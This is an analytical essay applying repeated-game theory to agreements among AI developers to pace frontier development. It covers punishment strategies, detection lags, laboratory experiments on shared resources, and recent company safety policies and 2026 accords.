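A developer that expects the others to forgive it will break the agreement. If the others resume the plan after one year, A's single large draw is worth as much to it as raising all its planned draws by 4% forever, and it hurts each of the others as much as a 4% cut to theirs. Every developer can reason this way, and if they all do so every year, they are back in the fish war.

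Cave therefore requires both that no country can gain by breaking the agreement alone and that the countries never all prefer to renegotiate what it prescribes. Cave defines an equilibrium of this kind for the fish war and concludes that threats can make the countries better off, but that repeated or severe breaches limit how far they can cooperate.

To survive renegotiation, a punishment has to benefit those who impose it. Suppose that after A breaches the agreement, the developers stay on the planner's path, but the other four cut A's share of all future draws on the allowance and divide the difference among themselves. Cutting A's share from 20% to just under 19.2% is enough to remove A's gain from the breach. The other four then have about 20.2% each, so none of them wants to forgive A. A accepts the smaller share because the race would be worth no more to it than 2.6% of the allowance.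 Each further breach requires another cut, and a developer that keeps cheating will eventually have so small a share that it prefers the race. This agrees with Cave's conclusion about repeated breaches.

However, a penalty that benefits A's rivals also gives them a reason to accuse A falsely. False accusations would be easy to make, since experts may be unable to estimate a single draw to within a factor of ten. Under the threat of a general race, nobody gains from a false accusation, but an honest mistake would badly hurt everyone. If there is a 1% chance each year that a false alarm sets off a permanent race, the expected loss to each of five developers is equivalent to cutting all its planned draws by 28%. If the chance is 5% a year, the loss is equivalent to a 63% cut.

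The developers could limit the damage with a shorter punishment. If they notice a breach within a year, one year of racing followed by a return to the plan is enough to deter it at δ = 0.95. With false alarms at 5% a year, each developer would then lose only about 9%. Permanent punishment is much harsher than necessary, at least if the developers are patient and can tell fairly quickly how much of the shared limit each has used.

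The oil cartel OPEC is a real example of countries using such threats. No authority above its members can enforce their quotas. Amir and Nannerup note that when some members overproduced for long periods, others, such as Saudi Arabia, sometimes responded by producing enough to create a glut. In Cave's equilibrium, the threat always deters, so nobody has to carry it out. OPEC's members have carried theirs out more than once, which suggests that they misjudged each other or could not observe production clearly.

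### When a breach wins a lead

When developers share an enforced limit on risk, a renewed race would use up what remains of their allowance, and in the basic model that is the only loss a race causes. Without an enforced limit, the threat has to deter developers through the danger of the race itself, and a developer that breaks the agreement may keep the customers it wins. Both the danger and the customers matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that race or pace.

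Fudenberg and Koh let the firms remember everything that has happened. Both firms pace until either stops pacing, then both race forever. They prove that when both firms start level with safety, the threat of permanent racing can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every level of capability they will pass through. No threat could hold a firm to less than it can secure by racing. The result requires racing to be an equilibrium, since otherwise a firm would not believe that its rival would keep racing.

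With the model's standard profits, this is the same lower cutoff above which pacing was already an equilibrium for firms without memory. Memory therefore does not widen the range of dangers at which firms can pace, probably because a firm without memory already responds to its rival's lead by racing to catch up. In the fish war, by contrast, cooperation is impossible without memory.

Below the lower cutoff, threats may fail completely. If firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing for ever is the only equilibrium from a level start, whatever they remember or threaten. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a firm is guaranteed a minimum payoff in every equilibrium, because if it pauses, its rival's own fear of disaster will hold the rival back somewhat. When firms discount quickly enough and safety advances at more than half of full speed, this minimum implies an upper bound on the probability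 of disaster by any date.

Firms can prefer an agreement that is unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms are patient enough compared with what they earn from their own progress, and the hazard stays constant once capability is ahead of safety, there is an equilibrium that both firms prefer to pacing. The firms take turns at risky development, and each accepts the other's turn because its own comes later. The threat of renewed racing can sustain this agreement just as it can sustain a pause, and the public would bear the risk.

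### How a hidden lead weakens the threat

Companies build models before they release them, and rivals see mainly what is released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L before a firm's rival can see its internal progress. A firm that stops pacing runs ahead in secret for that long. When the rival notices and starts to race, both firms move at full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead.

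The example used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) shows how much this matters. With a constant hazard λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, a breach is worth 1/(1.5 + λ) if the rival never responds and 1/(2 + λ) if it responds at once. The lag places the value between these two:

$$B(L)=\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-e^{-(1.5+\lambda)L}\left(\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-\frac{1}{2+\lambda}\right).$$

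Joint pacing is worth 0.4. At λ = 0.9, an unanswered breach is worth 0.417 and an immediately answered one 0.345, so everything depends on the lag. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, which is the limit that Fudenberg and Koh call L*. If one unit of time stands for twenty years, as before, the limits are these:

| Hazard a year while racing | Longest lag at which the firms can pace |
|---|---|
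| 2.5% (lower cutoff) | none |
| 3.0% | 1.8 years |
| 3.5% | 3.9 years |
| 4.0% | 7.0 years |
| 4.5% | 12.2 years |
| 5.0% or more (upper cutoff) | any |

If the danger from racing is below the lower cutoff, no detection lag is short enough to sustain an agreement. Above the upper cutoff, racing is so dangerous that a firm would lose by it even if its rival never found out, so the lag doesn't matter. Between the cutoffs, the more dangerous racing is, the longer firms can take to detect a breach without the agreement failing. Agreements are therefore most fragile where the danger is only just enough to justify them.

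The limits shrink when the market moves faster. If profits, hazards and the discount rate are all five times as large per year, so that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 50% a year, each lag in the table is one-fifth as long. At a hazard of 15% a year, the firms could then tolerate a lag of only about four months. By comparison, a gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons lasted eleven months.

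Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an embedded evaluator such as METR. That would shorten the lag and make a breach less attractive. But the evaluator would have to report progress to rivals as well as risks to the public, and companies have been careful to keep evaluators from passing information between them. Rivals also most need disclosure from the developer about to take the lead, which benefits most from secrecy.

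### What people do in laboratory experiments

Theory shows which agreements threats could support, but not whether people would use the threats. *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) tested this with pairs of people who shared a growing resource. A pair did best together by leaving the resource alone until it was large. To keep the game simple, people chose from at most three amounts at a time, and strategies that depend on past choices could support the best outcome. People still had difficulty cooperating, even when they had a lot to gain from it. The most common behaviour matched equilibrium rules that depend only on the current stock, as in the fish war. Such rules became less common as the rewards for cooperation rose.

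A second experiment found much more conditional cooperation in a game that differs from the fish war in one important way. Vespa and Wilson (2017), in *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, recruited students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session 14 of them played 15 games with changing, anonymous partners. After every round a game continued with a probability of 75%, which plays the part of a discount factor of 0.75. Each player chose in every round whether to hold back, and earned the following amounts in cents:

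| | Both hold back | Only one holds back | Neither holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor state | 100 each | 30, and 125 for the other | 60 each |
| Rich state | 200 each | 130, and 280 for the other | 190 each |

The game starts in the poor state. It moves to the rich state only if both players hold back, and returns to the poor state only if neither does. If players respond only to the current state, the game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which both hold back in the poor state and neither does in the rich state. They then alternate between the two states, and each earns an average of 138.6 cents a round. If both always held back, each would earn 175 cents. A trigger strategy can sustain constant restraint for any discount factor above 0.623.

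Most players tried for the better outcome. They held back about 75% of the time in the poor state. In the rich state they did so just under 70% of the time in the first five games but only a little more than 50% in the last five, so they became less cooperative with experience when the temptation was greatest. Vespa and Wilson then estimated which strategies best explained the choices. Trigger strategies accounted for about 30%, tit-for-tat (copying the other player's previous move) for about a quarter, and the memoryless equilibrium for slightly more than a fifth. When they cut the reward for exploiting a cooperative partner in the rich state from 280 to 250 cents, the share of strategies that lead to lasting cooperation rose from about 60% to 70%.

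Tit-for-tat is a milder threat than a permanent race, because a player using it holds back again as soon as the other does. Its popularity fits the calculation above, in which one year of racing was enough punishment.

The researchers also changed the game so that a player's choice affected only the state of later rounds and not the partner's earnings in the same round, which is how rivals affect each other in the fish war. Players then relied less on the past, and memoryless play became more common. In another version, choices affected the partner's earnings immediately but not the state, and players cooperated substantially less than in the original game. Cooperation was therefore strongest when players affected each other both immediately and through the state. AI developers affect each other in both ways, because they compete for customers now and share a risk later. This is a mildly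 hopeful sign for agreements among them, though the players were students who earned $19 on average and faced no competitors after the session.

Other experiments support the more pessimistic result. Mason and Phillips (1997) studied groups of two to five firms that harvested a common stock and sold in one market. The firms tended to hold back together when a harvest affected the others only in the same period, but not when it also reduced later stocks. In 2015 Noussair and colleagues ran an experiment outside the laboratory, in which 16 experienced recreational fishers, in fixed groups of four, chose their catches over four one-hour periods. A larger group catch lowered the next period's limit. The fishers understood the effects of overfishing well, but the experimenters found no cooperation.

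How fast the resource regrows also matters. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* presents a model in which users preserve a fast-growing stock without any agreement but deplete a slow-growing one. It also reports laboratory tests in which good natural conditions were necessary for effective management but not sufficient. A risk allowance does not regrow at all, so its conditions are unfavourable. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of players drew on a renewable stock in continuous time, and some used simple rules of thumb that kept about as much of the resource as the best equilibrium would. The players' aggressive strategies depended on the size of the initial stock, which suggests that it helps to begin while the stock is still healthy. Calzolari and colleagues (2016) similarly found, in a game about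 pollution, that cooperation deteriorated once a lot of pollution had accumulated.

Talking helped more than punishment in a 2010 experiment by Janssen and colleagues. Groups of five had four minutes to harvest tokens from a shared grid on a computer screen, where tokens regrew faster if more of them remained nearby. Groups that could neither talk nor punish stripped the grid quickly. Letting people pay to punish others did not by itself raise a group's earnings, while letting them send written messages raised earnings significantly. Groups that had only messages kept cooperating after the experimenters took the messages away, but cooperation faded in groups that had both messages and punishment and then lost both. If developers are similar, a threat of renewed racing will work best as a supplement to regular contact, and an agreement that relies on the threat alone may not last once the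 threat is gone.

### What developers have promised about their rivals

Several companies have written conditions about their rivals into their safety policies. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. In 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without them.

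These clauses look like trigger strategies, because each company holds back until another does not, but they are poorly designed as threats. A threat deters a rival only if carrying it out would hurt that rival, and OpenAI promises to loosen its safeguards only where this adds little to the danger. A careless competitor would lose almost nothing, except perhaps some customers to a less restricted OpenAI. The clauses also don't explain how a company would return to its old safeguards if the competitor improved. They are meant to protect a careful company from falling behind, and their effect is closer to Polborn's contest, in which the least restricted player sets the level for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor at least keeps it above that level.

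Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its policy commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is a sensible response to a rival that never slows down. But the condition gives rivals no reason to hold back, because they cannot get Anthropic to pause by pausing themselves, and if they catch up, Anthropic would not pause.

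In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back work on pacing. Fudenberg and Koh list it as a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter does not bind the signatories or their employers, but it shows the companies' leaders that many of their own staff would support restraint.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The heads of several rivals supported Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed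 out that Meta had delayed one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies' profits.

The exchange of promises about evaluators comes closest to a conditional agreement in this record, because one company acted and another publicly promised to match it. Both promises concern who may look inside the companies, and neither limits how fast a company may develop its models, so a company could keep its promise while racing at full speed. The second part of Amodei's proposal is the part that would need a threat to enforce it. To agree on it, the companies would have to name a speed or level of capability that outsiders can check, and decide what the others will do if a company exceeds it.

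On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The accord does not commit any signatory to slow down, or to respond if another company speeds up.

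States have promised even less. Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments agreed in late September on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government promised to limit its developers. The incident channel could still matter for a later agreement. False alarms were the most damaging weakness of a permanent threat in the calculation above, and a government that can ask its rival about a suspicious event is less likely to mistake an accident for a breach.

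Anthropic's pause in the general release of advanced models, reported on 30 November, is an act of restraint. It would work as an offer to rivals if Anthropic said which steps by them would prolong or end it. But a company that stops releasing models can go on improving them internally, and competitors then learn less about its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a pause in releases lengthens the lag unless somebody reports on the company's internal models. The METR employees working at Anthropic could do some of this reporting, but their task is to assess risk.
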